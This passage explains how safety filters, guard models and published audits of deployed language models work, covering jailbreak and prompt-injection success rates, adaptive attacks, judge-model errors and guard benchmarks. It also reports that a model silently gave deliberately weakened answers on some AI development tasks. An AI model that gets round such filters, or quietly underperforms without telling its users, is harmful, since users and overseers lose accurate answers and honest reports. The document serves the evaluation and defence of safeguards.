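# How safety filters around deployed language models fail, and what published audits have found

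## What a filtering layer is and what an audit tests

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies build assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude around these models, and they put a filtering layer between the model and its users. This layer is software that inspects requests and answers and can block, replace or reroute them. It is meant to stop harmful answers, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, and to keep the model from repeating its training texts word for word. An audit is a published test of a filter or a filtered system, with a stated method, conducted by the developer or by outsiders.

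Besides filtering, developers remove dangerous material from training data, train models to decline some requests and restrict who may use the strongest systems. The International AI Safety Report (2025), a review for policymakers chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this combination defence-in-depth, meaning safeguards at training, at deployment and in later monitoring, so that one failure does less damage. *Data Security in Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) places the filtering of inputs and outputs at the deployment stage. A company can therefore enforce its filters only while it runs the model on its own machines. The AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, notes in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that once a company publishes the weights, the numbers that hold what a model has learned, anyone who downloads them can disable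 the filters.

### One request, from account to log

The safeguards that apply to a request, such as a question about a virus, depend on which person or organisation holds the account, whether anyone has verified that identity, and whether earlier requests raised flags. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released that September, describes a stricter refusal boundary for accounts OpenAI rates as higher risk, tighter limits for users it believes to be under 18, and more permissive settings for vetted biologists and security researchers. OpenAI can also block an account entirely. Many people use the model through another firm's app, where OpenAI sees the firm's account and not the person. OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a guide for such firms, therefore recommends attaching a stable code to each end user, so that OpenAI can block one person without cutting off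 all the firm's customers.

The question then goes to the input filter, which may read much more than the question. Anthropic explains in *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, a help page for its strongest public models, that its checks cover everything the model reads, including memory, files and web search results. Text that the user never typed can therefore trigger a block.

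The filter produces a label or a score. The simplest filters look for listed words or patterns. Most filters that matter for audits are classifiers, programs that have learned from examples to sort text into categories. Some of these are guard models, which are separate language models that developers train to label text as safe or unsafe. Running a large classifier on every message takes money and time, so OpenAI uses two steps. A fast classifier checks only whether a conversation touches on biology or cybersecurity. If it does, a slower model reasons about the content, checks it against a list of threats, and blocks high-risk answers.

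When an input filter flags a request, the user may get an error message, a stock refusal or an answer from a weaker model. When Anthropic's classifiers flag certain requests to a Fable model, the company's apps by default rerun the request on a less capable Opus model, show a notice and label the answer with the name of the model that wrote it. A few kinds of request get no substitute answer. Fortune (2026) reported in June that for some AI development work, Fable 5 itself answered but gave a deliberately weakened answer, and the user received no notice. Anthropic now lists a narrow set of such tasks among those that switch models visibly. An outside tester can count blocks and visible switches but may mistake a weakened answer for the best the model can do.

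A question that passes the filter reaches the model, which refusal training has taught to decline certain requests. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, describes the usual methods in its report *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*. Developers train the model on examples of good refusals, then reward the kinds of answer that human raters prefer, or that other AI systems rate well against written principles. This training changes the model's behaviour but not its underlying abilities, which is a good reason to have a second check outside the model. OpenAI trains the refusals and the classifiers separately, so that their mistakes are less likely to coincide. The model may answer in full, decline, or give only the safe part of an answer.

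An output filter checks what the model has written, so it can catch a dangerous answer to an innocent-looking question and allow a harmless answer to an alarming one. Timing is difficult because assistants usually display an answer while the model is still producing it, a practice called streaming. If the filter waits for the whole answer, it can assess the text in context, but the user has to wait too. If it runs during streaming, it has to assess unfinished text, and the user may have read several paragraphs before it steps in. Anthropic's billing rules cover this case by charging the customer for the text that arrived before the block.

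For higher-risk uses, OpenAI has a compromise in which small classifiers monitor the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while writing. If these suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the stream while a separate check runs, then either resumes or blocks it. For a user who may be violating its policies, OpenAI can also hold back the first word until a check has passed. When an output filter blocks an answer, the standard design replaces it with a brief apology, according to *SoK*, a survey of such filters (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025). That apology can look just like a refusal that the model wrote itself.

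After a conversation ends, the company can search its logs for patterns that no check of a single message would reveal, such as a harmful project split into acceptable-looking steps over several sessions. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* lists the tools used: classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known material. Automated review comes first, and staff look at some of the cases. The company may then warn the user, apply stricter filters, or suspend or ban the account. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes temporary suspensions during a review and a way to appeal. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers may report severe cases to law enforcement.

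This kind of review depends on keeping records, which some customers do not want. OpenAI offers certain organisations zero data retention, and it adds cybersecurity checks on individual requests from those that use it.

### Three failures

The failure that gets the most attention is harmful content getting through. GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025), a briefing from the US Government Accountability Office, counts deepfakes and similar material as harmful, along with any information or advice that helps people build weapons, commit crimes or hurt themselves. In practice, each company defines harmful content in its own usage policy, so two audits can judge the same answer differently. A bypass, or jailbreak, is any way of asking that obtains an answer the safeguards were meant to stop. Wang and colleagues count an attempt as successful only if the filter allows the exchange and the model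 produces the harmful content. Auditors worry most about the universal jailbreak, a reusable bypass that works on most harmful requests in a domain. Someone who wants to do serious damage will probably need many answers, and with a universal jailbreak they don't have to find a new bypass for each one.

A model can also output text it was trained on. During training, the developer's software has the model predict each next word in an enormous body of text and adjusts the weights slightly so that the real next word becomes more probable. For most passages the lasting effect is general, an improvement in grammar, facts and style. But a passage that occurs many times in the data, such as a famous poem or a standard software licence, gets the same adjustments repeatedly, until the model gives a very high probability to every next word of that text. The model doesn't contain the poem as a file,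 but when it is given the opening line, its most probable continuation is the second line, then the third. Storing particular training texts in the weights this way is called memorization, and getting a model to output them word for word, or nearly so, is called extraction.

A classifier trained to detect dangerous content like weapons advice is not designed to block a page from a novel. Companies that want to catch copied text need a different tool, such as a verbatim filter, which blocks output that matches a stored collection of protected text. Copyright is one concern, and privacy is another because training data can include names, addresses and private correspondence.

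Filters also block harmless requests. Some of these false alarms are errors, but others are deliberate. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a safety margin, a band of requests that are very likely innocent but that the company's classifier blocks anyway. Anthropic released Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, reasoning that the alternative was to keep the model from everyone for weeks or months longer. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* says that a notice of an extra check does not by itself mean that a user has broken a rule. Safety margins give auditors a reason to test for false alarms and misses together, since a filter that blocked everything would be useless even though its miss rate, the share of harmful items it lets through, would be zero.

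### Four kinds of audit

Developers test their own systems with advantages that outsiders lack. Much of this testing is red-teaming, in which people or programs play the attacker. OpenAI's red-teamers could read the model's private reasoning and the filters' internal policies, which customers don't see, and one measured part of the automated work took an estimated 200,000 hours of graphics-processor time. The company tested fixed sets of known attacks and also used adaptive testing, in which the tester changes each attempt based on how the filter responds. But the developer also decides what to publish. OpenAI describes its published account as a summary of an internal report that omits, among other things, details that might help attackers. Withholding those details is reasonable, but it prevents readers from checking the part they would most like to see.

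In a bounty program, the developer pays outsiders who find a way past the filter and report it under agreed terms. This attracts patient testers with unusual skills and gives them a reason to tell the company first. The terms also limit what a bounty can show, because people look for the failures that earn money. An unclaimed prize may mean that the filter is strong or that few capable people tried.

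Outside bodies can also test with the developer's help, as the AI Security Institute does with several leading companies before and after release. For Astra, OpenAI gave three private red-teaming firms a special connection that showed them the stage at which a block occurred, and asked them to share their attempts so that it could reproduce and fix the failures. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, separately tested whether the safeguarded system refused harmful requests and still allowed harmless ones. Such testers are more independent than employees and see more than customers do, but they still depend on the company for access, and the public may not hear everything they find. The AI Security Institute acknowledges in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had until then shared its results mainly with government and the companies.

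In a covert test, the auditor opens an ordinary account at the ordinary price without telling the company. Academics and journalists can do this without anyone's permission. It is the only one of the four in which the company cannot prepare, so it comes closest to what a real user would meet. However, the auditor sees only what appears on the screen and often cannot tell which layer stopped a request. Account enforcement can also affect the results, because someone who sends hundreds of harmful requests looks like a misuser and the company may respond with stricter filters or a ban. The second half of the test may then measure a different system from the first.

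An audit needs a standard to test against, whoever runs it. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* asks developers to state what their safeguards must prevent and which attackers they have in mind before gathering evidence.

### Testing the model and testing the product

Auditors can test the model alone, with the filters switched off, or the whole product as customers get it. OpenAI does both. Its benchmark of difficult requests and its main jailbreak tests use the model alone, to make sure that the model's own behaviour is acceptable, while separate red-teaming exercises cover the model together with its safeguards. A bypass that defeats the model may fail against the product because an output filter catches the answer. The product may block more harmless requests, since any layer can raise a false alarm. The whole product can also score well because a strong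 filter makes up for a weak model, which leaves the product vulnerable if the filter later fails. The Frontier Model Forum recommends both approaches because testing one component shows where a weakness lies, and testing the combination can expose faults that appear only when sound components work together.

Rerouting also makes the comparison harder, because the resulting score reflects two models and a filter. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because the system refused some test questions or sent them to an older Opus model. The article adds that some evaluators withheld their private questions because Anthropic required users to let it keep prompts and answers for 30 days.

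The same model can also be available through products with different safeguards, so two auditors who send it the same question on the same day can be testing different filtering layers. Anthropic's apps switch models automatically, while programmers who connect to the same model directly have to set up switching themselves. OpenAI likewise applies different cybersecurity safeguards in its programming interface and in Codex, its coding assistant.

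## How the reliability of a filter is measured

A classifier usually gives each text a score, and the filter blocks or flags texts that score above a threshold the company chooses. The miss rate is the share of harmful texts that the filter lets through, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless texts that it blocks. Lowering the threshold reduces the miss rate but increases the false alarm rate. To reduce both at once, the company needs a better classifier.

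### Why most alerts can be false

Precision is the share of alerts that are correct. Unlike the two error rates, it depends heavily on how common harmful requests are. Suppose an assistant receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are harmful. A filter that catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless ones produces 95 correct alerts and about 50,000 false ones, so only about one alert in 527 is correct.

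The middle row of this table shows that case. The other rows show invented but plausible figures for the same filter at a lower and a higher threshold.

| Threshold | Harmful requests caught | False alarm rate | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99% | 3% | 99 | about 300,000 | 0.03% |
| Middle | 95% | 0.5% | 95 | about 50,000 | 0.19% |
| High | 80% | 0.05% | 80 | about 5,000 | 1.6% |

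The middle filter can look far more precise in a laboratory test, where half the requests may be harmful. On 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless requests, it would produce 950 true alerts and 5 false ones, a precision above 99%. A precision figure therefore means little unless the tester also reports what share of the requests were harmful.

These numbers help explain why OpenAI puts a slower reasoning model behind its fast classifier. If a second check with the same error rates were applied only to the flagged requests, and its errors were independent of the first filter's, it would confirm about 90 of the 95 true alerts and only 250 of the 50,000 false ones. Precision would rise to about 26%. The system would also miss about five more harmful requests, because a request would have to trigger both checks before the system acted on it.

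### Repeated tries, layers and perfect scores

If a filter misses a harmful request with probability m on each try, and the tries are independent, it stops all k tries with probability (1−m)^k. The chance that at least one gets through is therefore 1−(1−m)^k. With a 1% miss rate and 100 tries, that chance is 63%.

In practice, tries are rarely independent. Resending identical text gains nothing if the classifier always returns the same score, but someone who learns from each block may succeed more often than the formula predicts. Account bans also limit k, the number of tries.

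When either of two layers can block a request, the combined miss rate is the first layer's miss rate multiplied by the second layer's miss rate on the harmful requests that the first one missed. Two layers that each miss 10% of harmful requests will together miss 1% if their errors are independent, but still 10% if they miss exactly the same requests. Testing the layers separately can't show which case applies. Adding a layer can also increase false alarms. Two independent layers that each block 0.5% of harmless requests will together block almost 1%.

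Audits of strong filters often find no failures, but the true failure rate may still be above zero. If that rate is p, the chance of seeing n trials in a row without a failure is (1−p)^n. Setting that chance at 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, the upper 95% bound on the failure rate. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

The number of independent results in a test, n, can be hard to determine. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a test that Anthropic commissioned of its coding assistant, Claude Code. The test measured resistance to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI system reads, such as a web page. An outside firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each and reported an attack success rate of 0.00%. If all 720 runs were independent, the upper bound on the true rate would be about 0.4%. But ten runs of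 one scenario will often turn out the same way. If they always do, the test contains only 72 independent results, and the bound is nearer 4%. The technology news site VentureBeat also reports a success rate of zero across 129 test environments for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, with its safeguards on and its step-by-step reasoning off. If each environment counts as one result, this is compatible with a true rate of up to 2.3%.

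### What the headline measures mean

The most common measure in published audits is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce what the safeguards were meant to prevent. It resembles a miss rate, but it covers only attempts designed to get through, and it depends on the tester's choices, including what counts as success. Gray Swan, a security company, ran a prompt injection contest in which an attack counted only if the AI system carried out the harmful action and hid it from the user. The 464 participants made more than 272,000 attempts and succeeded 8,648 times, a rate of about 3%. Without the concealment rule, the rate for the same attempts would have been the same or higher. The rate also averages over strong and weak contestants, although companies worry mainly about the strong ones.

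Testers also choose which attacks to include. VentureBeat compared figures from two developers' safety documents. An attacker that adapted to Opus 4.8 succeeded in 31.5% of attempts against the model without its safeguards. OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 a robustness score of 0.963 against known attacks, which corresponds to a failure rate of about 4%. The two companies measured different things, so the gap is not evidence that GPT-5.5 was eight times as resistant.

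Some audits report how many working hours experts need to find a universal jailbreak. This comes closer to what a defender wants to know, which is how much effort an attacker needs to get harmful answers regularly. The number depends on the experts, their tools and how much of the system they can see. It is also easy to confuse with total testing time. VentureBeat reports that OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5 described more than 5,000 hours of testing by over 400 outsiders, which averages about 12 hours a person but doesn't show how long anyone took to find a first success. If the experts stop without finding a jailbreak, their hours are only a lower limit on the time needed. The measure also covers only discovery, and once someone shares a jailbreak, the next user may need only minutes.

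A third measure, used by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, is the estimated dollar cost of finding a universal jailbreak, defined as one that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) bases the estimate on a hypothetical attacker who tries a large pool of candidate bypasses in random order, giving each a short test and the promising ones a long test. The estimated cost is the price of one attempt, multiplied by the number of candidates tried before the first success and by the number of attempts spent on each. The formula counts ten variations on one idea as roughly one discovery, because they are harder to find by chance than ten unrelated ones.

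The estimated cost of a jailbreak depends heavily on how that cost is defined. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives $24 for one model's cybersecurity answers, which appears to be the money spent on testing divided by the number of jailbreaks found. The fuller calculation in the technical report gives $206 for the same model and domain. The estimate also depends on the assumed attacker. For another model, leaving out the short test raises it from $581 to about $6,200. Timm and colleagues found that such changes altered the dollar amounts but not the ranking of models, so the ranking deserves more trust than the amounts. The estimates also assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit.

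Where the search found no successes, the report uses the rule of three to calculate a floor of $14,200. The floor is the same for every model and domain without a success, so it reflects how extensive the search was more than how strong any particular filter is. It applies only to an attacker who searches in the same way.

The resilience gap is the share of safe answers under normal conditions minus the share under attack. The measure comes from *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025), a paper by MLCommons, a consortium that builds shared tests for AI systems. The consortium gave 39 openly downloadable text models 1,200 prompts covering twelve kinds of harm, then repeated the test with versions of the prompts rewritten using known bypass techniques. The share of safe answers fell from 79.89% to 60.07%, a gap of about 20 percentage points. No model did better under attack,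 and 35 of the 39 dropped at least one grade on the benchmark's five-step scale.

Subtracting one rate from the other distinguishes a model that answers ordinary harmful questions too readily from one that refuses them but answers under attack. A single score would combine these two weaknesses. But a small gap can also mean that a model gave relatively few safe answers even before the attack. Sexual content had the smallest gap of the twelve categories, 6.41 points, and also the lowest share of safe answers under attack, 52.87%. Interpreting the gap therefore requires both of the rates used to calculate it.

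The gap is also an average that weights every technique equally. Goel and colleagues found that a few techniques had large effects while the weakest did almost nothing, so adding weak techniques makes every model look better. A real attacker would keep only the techniques that work. The paper therefore says that its grades are not an assessment of risk. The grades also don't cover commercial assistants, because the consortium's policy for unfinished benchmarks limited the test to open-weight models, with their names withheld.

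### When the judge is wrong

All of these measures depend on deciding whether an answer was harmful. People can't read hundreds of thousands of answers, so most large audits use another language model to judge them. Judging is hard partly because an answer's opening can be misleading. Timm and colleagues told their human labellers that an answer may open with an apology and still deliver the harmful content, or open eagerly and contain nothing useful.

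A judge makes the same two kinds of error as a filter. For the MLCommons benchmark, Goel and colleagues compared five candidate judges on 921 items with known labels. The one they chose passed 17.1% of unsafe answers as safe and flagged 29.7% of safe answers as unsafe. Another passed only 11.4% of the unsafe answers but flagged 75.9% of the safe ones. A third passed 84.8% of the unsafe answers and flagged 1.3% of the safe ones. The team gave priority to catching unsafe answers and acknowledged that the chosen judge was not accurate enough for a finished benchmark.

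Errors of this size could account for much of the 20-point resilience gap. On the rewritten prompts, they would turn a true safe rate of 81% into the published 60%. The judge's error rates must have been different on the original prompts, where the models averaged almost 80%, because at these rates even a model that always answered safely would score only about 70%. The 81% figure is a rough correction and doesn't prove that the models resisted better than reported.

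MLCommons has since recognised the problem. In *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026) set out a new way to classify and sample attacks but published no scores, explaining that nobody had measured the judge's reliability separately for each type of attack and that an overall accuracy figure could hide blind spots. MLCommons had planned to release the full benchmark in early 2026, but its benchmark page still lists version 0.5, a draft.

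FAR.AI's judge tends to undercount successful jailbreaks. It combines three automatic ratings, and an answer counts as a success only if it passes all three. When staff checked the judge against their own labels for 600 answers, they found that it wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failed attempts as successes and missed 23.6% of the successful ones. Timm and colleagues conclude that there may be more jailbreaks than they counted, but argue that the comparison between models still holds.

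The judge's missed successes matter more under the three-quarters rule. With average judge error, a bypass that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% and not count as universal. In biology, where the judge missed a third of successes, even a bypass that always worked would score about 67%. These estimates assume that the errors are spread evenly, which can't be true in biology because the audit recorded some universal jailbreaks there on an older model. Even so, finding no universal jailbreaks in biology is weaker evidence of their absence than it appears.

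For a very strong system, the judge's false positives become the bigger concern because real bypasses are rare. Most of the filter's alerts in the first example were false for the same reason. Of 100 answers from GPT-5.5 in FAR.AI's check, the judge flagged two as successful bypasses, and the human reviewers found none. A reported success rate of 2% would have consisted entirely of the judge's errors. When the judge flags so few answers, people can and should read them all.

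Even when a judge correctly decides that a model complied, the answer may not help anyone. Timm and colleagues checked that answers were specific and relevant, but did not test whether they were correct.

### Fixed tests and adaptive tests

A fixed test set is a list of attempts that the tester prepares in advance. It is easy to repeat and allows a fair comparison because every system faces the same attempts. But it tends to overstate a filter's reliability, because developers may have trained on the list or blocked its particular wording, especially when it is public. The MLCommons draft took its prompts from a published practice set, whereas the consortium's main safety benchmark keeps a second set hidden. FAR.AI rewrote publicly known techniques because it expected companies to have blocked the exact originals.

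Keeping test prompts secret solves only part of the problem, because a fixed list can't adapt when the filter blocks something, while a determined person can. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested 12 published defences with attacks tuned against each one. The original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences, but the tuned attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. In the paper's comparison with human testers, people succeeded in every scenario, while the fixed attack succeeded in none.

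Something similar happened after the Claude Code test. The commissioned evaluation had given a result of 0.00%, but according to Heaton, the security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed an attack specifically for Claude Code that succeeded in roughly 60 to 80% of a small number of tries. This doesn't contradict the rule of three, because the 4% bound covers only scenarios like the 72 in the test, and Rehberger's was different. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) made the same point about 6,000 failed attempts to subvert an AI system. If those attempts were independent, the rule of three would put the bound at 0.05%, but Willison thought the result, though impressive, was no guarantee against someone with a more sophisticated approach.

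The tester's skill affects the result even when the attacks are fixed in advance. FAR.AI used two sets of fixed attacks: 1,000 random combinations of known techniques, and 500 combinations that an experienced tester specified by hand. Against the two models that failed, the hand-specified set produced six and thirteen times as many universal jailbreaks as the random set, despite being half the size.

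Only adaptive testing can justify a claim that a filter is strong, but its results are hard to compare because each system faces different attempts and the outcome depends on the testers' skill and budget. A sensible audit would use a fixed set of attempts to compare systems or detect a decline after an update, and adaptive testing to estimate what a capable attacker could do.

### A proposed standard for biology

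Companies choose their own measures, so even filters with the same purpose are difficult to compare. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, proposed a remedy in its June 2026 report, *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, which makes seven recommendations under four principles.

Under the first principle, comparability, companies would run the same benchmarks and publish the results for each category of biological risk, along with the false alarm rate on harmless prompts. They would also report in a standard form how easily someone can bypass the safeguards and how capable the model is once they are bypassed. Under the second principle, a company would report separately on each major way it offers a model, rather than once per model.

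Under the third principle, companies would state in advance how safeguard requirements tighten as a model becomes more useful for biological work, and how they reassess their safeguards after new findings. Under the fourth, they would protect legitimate science by giving vetted researchers special access, with extra oversight wherever they relax the model's restrictions.

Some of the necessary tests already exist. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* presents a benchmark that scores models on both refusing dangerous biology questions and answering safe ones. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) applied the same idea to 16 combinations of a model and the software that runs it as an agent. The systems missed many concealed threats and also refused a significant share of routine research tasks. Refusal rates varied so much between providers that the paper found no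 consensus on how much research value to give up for safety. A common standard would make those choices visible, but someone would still have to decide which are acceptable.

GovAI also sketches "safeguard levels", which would rate the kinds of attacker a whole system can withstand, based on combined results for all its parts, including access controls and later monitoring. Much of the evidence for such a rating is missing because today's evaluations mostly cover the model itself. Combining results is also difficult because the parts may share errors. A working group at the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, is developing related reporting practices. NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026) separates what an evaluation examines, such as a model, a configured system or a set of safeguards, from the conclusions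 its findings can support.

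## Guard models and platform filters sold as separate products

A firm that builds a product on someone else's language model can download a ready-made guard model, such as Meta's Llama Guard or Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, or switch on the filters that come with a cloud service. Researchers can run the downloadable guards on their own machines without risking an account ban, which makes these guards much easier to audit than the filters inside ChatGPT or Claude.

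### How a guard model reaches a verdict

Meta made the first Llama Guard in 2023 by fine-tuning an ordinary language model to judge conversations, and later guards work in much the same way. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes the guard built by Alibaba's Qwen team in detail.

Software first assembles a prompt for the guard that contains instructions, a list of harm categories with definitions, the conversation to judge and the format for the answer. Qwen3Guard's list has nine categories: violence, non-violent crime, sexual content, personal information, suicide and self-harm, unethical acts such as hate speech, political falsehoods, copyright violations and, for users' requests only, attempted jailbreaks.

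The guard then continues the text, as any language model would, by writing a label (safe, controversial or unsafe) and a category. If it is judging an assistant's answer, it also notes whether the answer was a refusal. *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety test for Arabic language models, describes using simple pattern-matching software to extract the label from this output. The filter then blocks the text or lets it through.

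Besides the guard's written label, software can read the probability that the guard gave to the word "unsafe" and compare it with a threshold. With a two-label guard, using only the label usually amounts to a threshold of about 50%. In *How To Use Decision Models for Evals*, Husain and Saha (2026) noticed that many users of newer classifiers that return a score directly also left the threshold at 0.50 without checking whether it suited their task.

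Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label gives deployers a coarse threshold, since they can treat controversial texts as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). To create the label, the Qwen team split its training data in half and trained two models on each half, one stricter and one more lenient. It then ran each pair on the half that pair had not seen, and labeled a text "controversial" when the two models disagreed.

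The choice of mode makes a large difference. The report uses the F1 score, which combines precision with the share of harmful texts caught, and is out of 100. On ToxicChat, a set of real chatbot requests, the largest Qwen3Guard scores 82.8 in loose mode and 68.9 in strict mode. On Aegis, another public test set, it scores 76.0 in loose mode and 91.4 in strict mode. The people who labelled the two sets disagreed about what counts as harmful, so neither mode suits both.

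This also affects the headline result, an average of 90.0 for the largest model on seven English sets of requests, because the report uses whichever mode scored better on each set. A deployer has to choose a mode without knowing the right answers. Using either mode throughout would give an average of about 86, slightly below the 87.0 of a rival guard, PolyGuard.

Some newer guard models let the deployer write the policy. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* lists OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard and IBM's Granite Guardian among them. A children's tutoring service and a crime-fiction site could use the same guard with different rules, although a test under one policy would be weak evidence of its reliability under the other.

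### Keyword rules, small classifiers and cloud services

Keyword rules are the cheapest alternative. They work well for text with a fixed form, such as phone numbers, and anyone can see why a rule blocked something. But they miss harmful requests that avoid the listed words.

A small classifier gives a score without writing any text. Meta's Prompt Guard, which looks for jailbreaks and similar attacks, has 86 million weights, roughly a hundredth as many as a typical guard model. Wang and colleagues found that Prompt Guard used almost no extra memory, whereas a guard model requires the deployer to load a second language model. They also found that the same guard adds more delay when it filters outputs than when it filters inputs.

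Customers of OpenAI's Moderation service send text to a classifier on OpenAI's machines and receive a judgment. Cloud platforms offer broader packages. Unit 42's *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* describes those on three large platforms, which include filters for harmful content and for attempts to manipulate the model, blocklists that customers can write themselves, and checks for personal data in the output. Customers can also adjust the sensitivity, but the strictest setting is often called "low", meaning a low tolerance for risk, so someone who assumes that "high" means high protection would choose the most permissive filter. Unit 42 belongs to Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products for AI systems.

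### Ten guards on public and new prompts

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025), from the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, tested ten downloadable guard models on 1,445 prompts in 21 categories. About two thirds of the prompts were harmful. Most came from public collections, including real jailbreaks that people had shared online in 2022 and 2023, but Young wrote 145 new ones for the test. Each guard judged each prompt once, and software sorted its reply into "refuse" or "allow".

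The largest Qwen3Guard did best, with 85.3% of its verdicts correct. It caught 82.0% of the harmful prompts and allowed 91.2% of the harmless ones. Llama Guard 3 8B allowed 97.3% of the harmless prompts but caught only 21.8% of the harmful ones. In the Qwen team's tests, the same Llama Guard had scored 99.0 on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. HarmBench's requests are mostly direct, whereas many of Young's prompts hid the harmful request in other text.

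Accuracy, like precision, depends on the mix of harmful and harmless prompts. If only 1% of the prompts had been harmful, the same error rates would have given Llama Guard 3 8B an accuracy of 96.5% and Qwen3Guard 91.1%, reversing their order. The mix probably also contributed to Young's finding that smaller guards beat larger ones from the same family. Llama Guard 3 1B was more accurate than the 8B version even though it misclassified 36% of the harmless prompts, which had little effect on its accuracy because most of the test prompts were harmful.

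Young then separated the public prompts from the new ones. Qwen3Guard's accuracy was 91.0% on the public prompts and 33.8% on the new ones, the largest drop of any guard in the comparison. The paper gives both figures for nine guards, and all nine were less accurate on the new prompts.

The mix of harmful and harmless prompts also distorts this comparison. The paper's category counts imply that the public set had about 800 harmful and 500 harmless prompts, while the new set had 135 harmful and 10 harmless. A guard that allowed everything would score 38% on the first set and 7% on the second, even though it detected no harm in either. Combining the published figures gives an estimate of the share of harmful prompts each guard caught.

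| Guard | Accuracy, public prompts | Accuracy, new prompts | Harmful prompts caught, public | Harmful prompts caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | about 90% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard 7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | about 84% | 37–44% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | about 82% | 43–50% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | about 50% | 46–53% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | about 22% | 19–27% |

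The ranges in the last column allow for any result on the ten harmless prompts. Detection fell sharply for the three strongest guards. It barely changed for the last two, and most or all of their fall in accuracy came from the shortage of harmless prompts. Young recommends Granite Guardian 3.2 5B as the guard that generalises best, but its detection rate stayed about the same because it was already low on the public prompts.

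Young suggests test-set contamination as a possible cause. Contamination means that a model's training data included the test questions, so a good score partly reflects memory. The public prompts had been online for years, and guard developers look for such material. But Young acknowledges that the test can't prove contamination. The guards may have learned the style of public jailbreaks without seeing these particular ones, or the new prompts may have been harder. Many of the new prompts presented a harmful aim as ordinary business or research, and the guards together got 96.8% of the business ones wrong. Testing the guards on new prompts written in the old public style would help separate these explanations, because good results would make contamination less likely.

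The labels may also account for some of the fall. The new prompts that Young counted as harmful included pleas for a refund after the deadline and borderline questions about safety at home. A guard with Qwen3Guard's nine categories could reasonably classify some of these as safe. Young reports that the people who labelled the new prompts agreed closely with one another, but the guards' makers might have chosen different labels. Young also chose styles of attack that seemed likely to succeed, and the new set was small, with a margin of error of about 8 percentage points.

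Two guards sometimes answered the prompt instead of judging it. This happened in 13.6% of replies from NVIDIA's Nemotron Safety Guard and 11.1% of those from Granite Guardian 3.2 5B. Some of the replies contained the harmful material that the guard should have flagged. According to Young, both guards began as general assistants, and some prompts brought back the older behaviour. Young identified these cases with software that searched for long, conversational replies, and checked only a sample by hand.

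Young argues that such a guard becomes a route to harmful content, but this would require a product to show users what the guard wrote, and a filter normally extracts only the label. The more likely danger is that the guard produces no label. Granite Guardian 3.2 5B correctly flagged 49.9% of the harmful prompts and, according to Young's error analysis, wrongly allowed 12.5%. The remaining 38% apparently produced no verdict that the software could read. A product that blocks requests when the verdict is unreadable would have stopped about 87% of the harmful prompts, while one that allows them would have stopped only half. How a product handles unreadable verdicts therefore matters more here than most differences between guards.

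Changing a guard's instructions can also affect its results. Young ran five of the guards with seven versions of the surrounding text. Qwen3Guard's accuracy varied by only 1 percentage point, but the accuracy of ShieldGemma 2B, a small guard from Google, ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%. With some versions, Nemotron gave unreadable replies to 13% to 21% of the prompts. A deployer who rewrites a guard's instructions should therefore test it again. However, when Wang and colleagues gave several guards 203 texts containing hidden instructions, all of them kept judging the texts, although they missed many of the attacks.

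Other tests rank the guards differently. IBM Research's *IBM’s safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* reports that Granite Guardian 3.2 5B came in the top three on GuardBench, a collection of 40 datasets assembled by researchers at the European Commission. The same guard came seventh of ten in Young's test. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, partnered with NVIDIA to compare newer guards, including some made by NVIDIA, on 7,232 prompts. The comparison used three public datasets from 2023 and 2024, so contamination could affect its results too. It tested only users' prompts, not assistants' answers.

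Young's test is good evidence that a guard's score on public prompts can greatly overstate how well it will handle unfamiliar ones. The test can't be used to estimate a guard's miss rate on real traffic. All the prompts were single messages in English, and Young excluded commercial services because their terms restrict this kind of testing. Young also tested the guards alone, so the results don't show how many of the missed prompts an assistant would have refused anyway.

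### Security, speed and usefulness together

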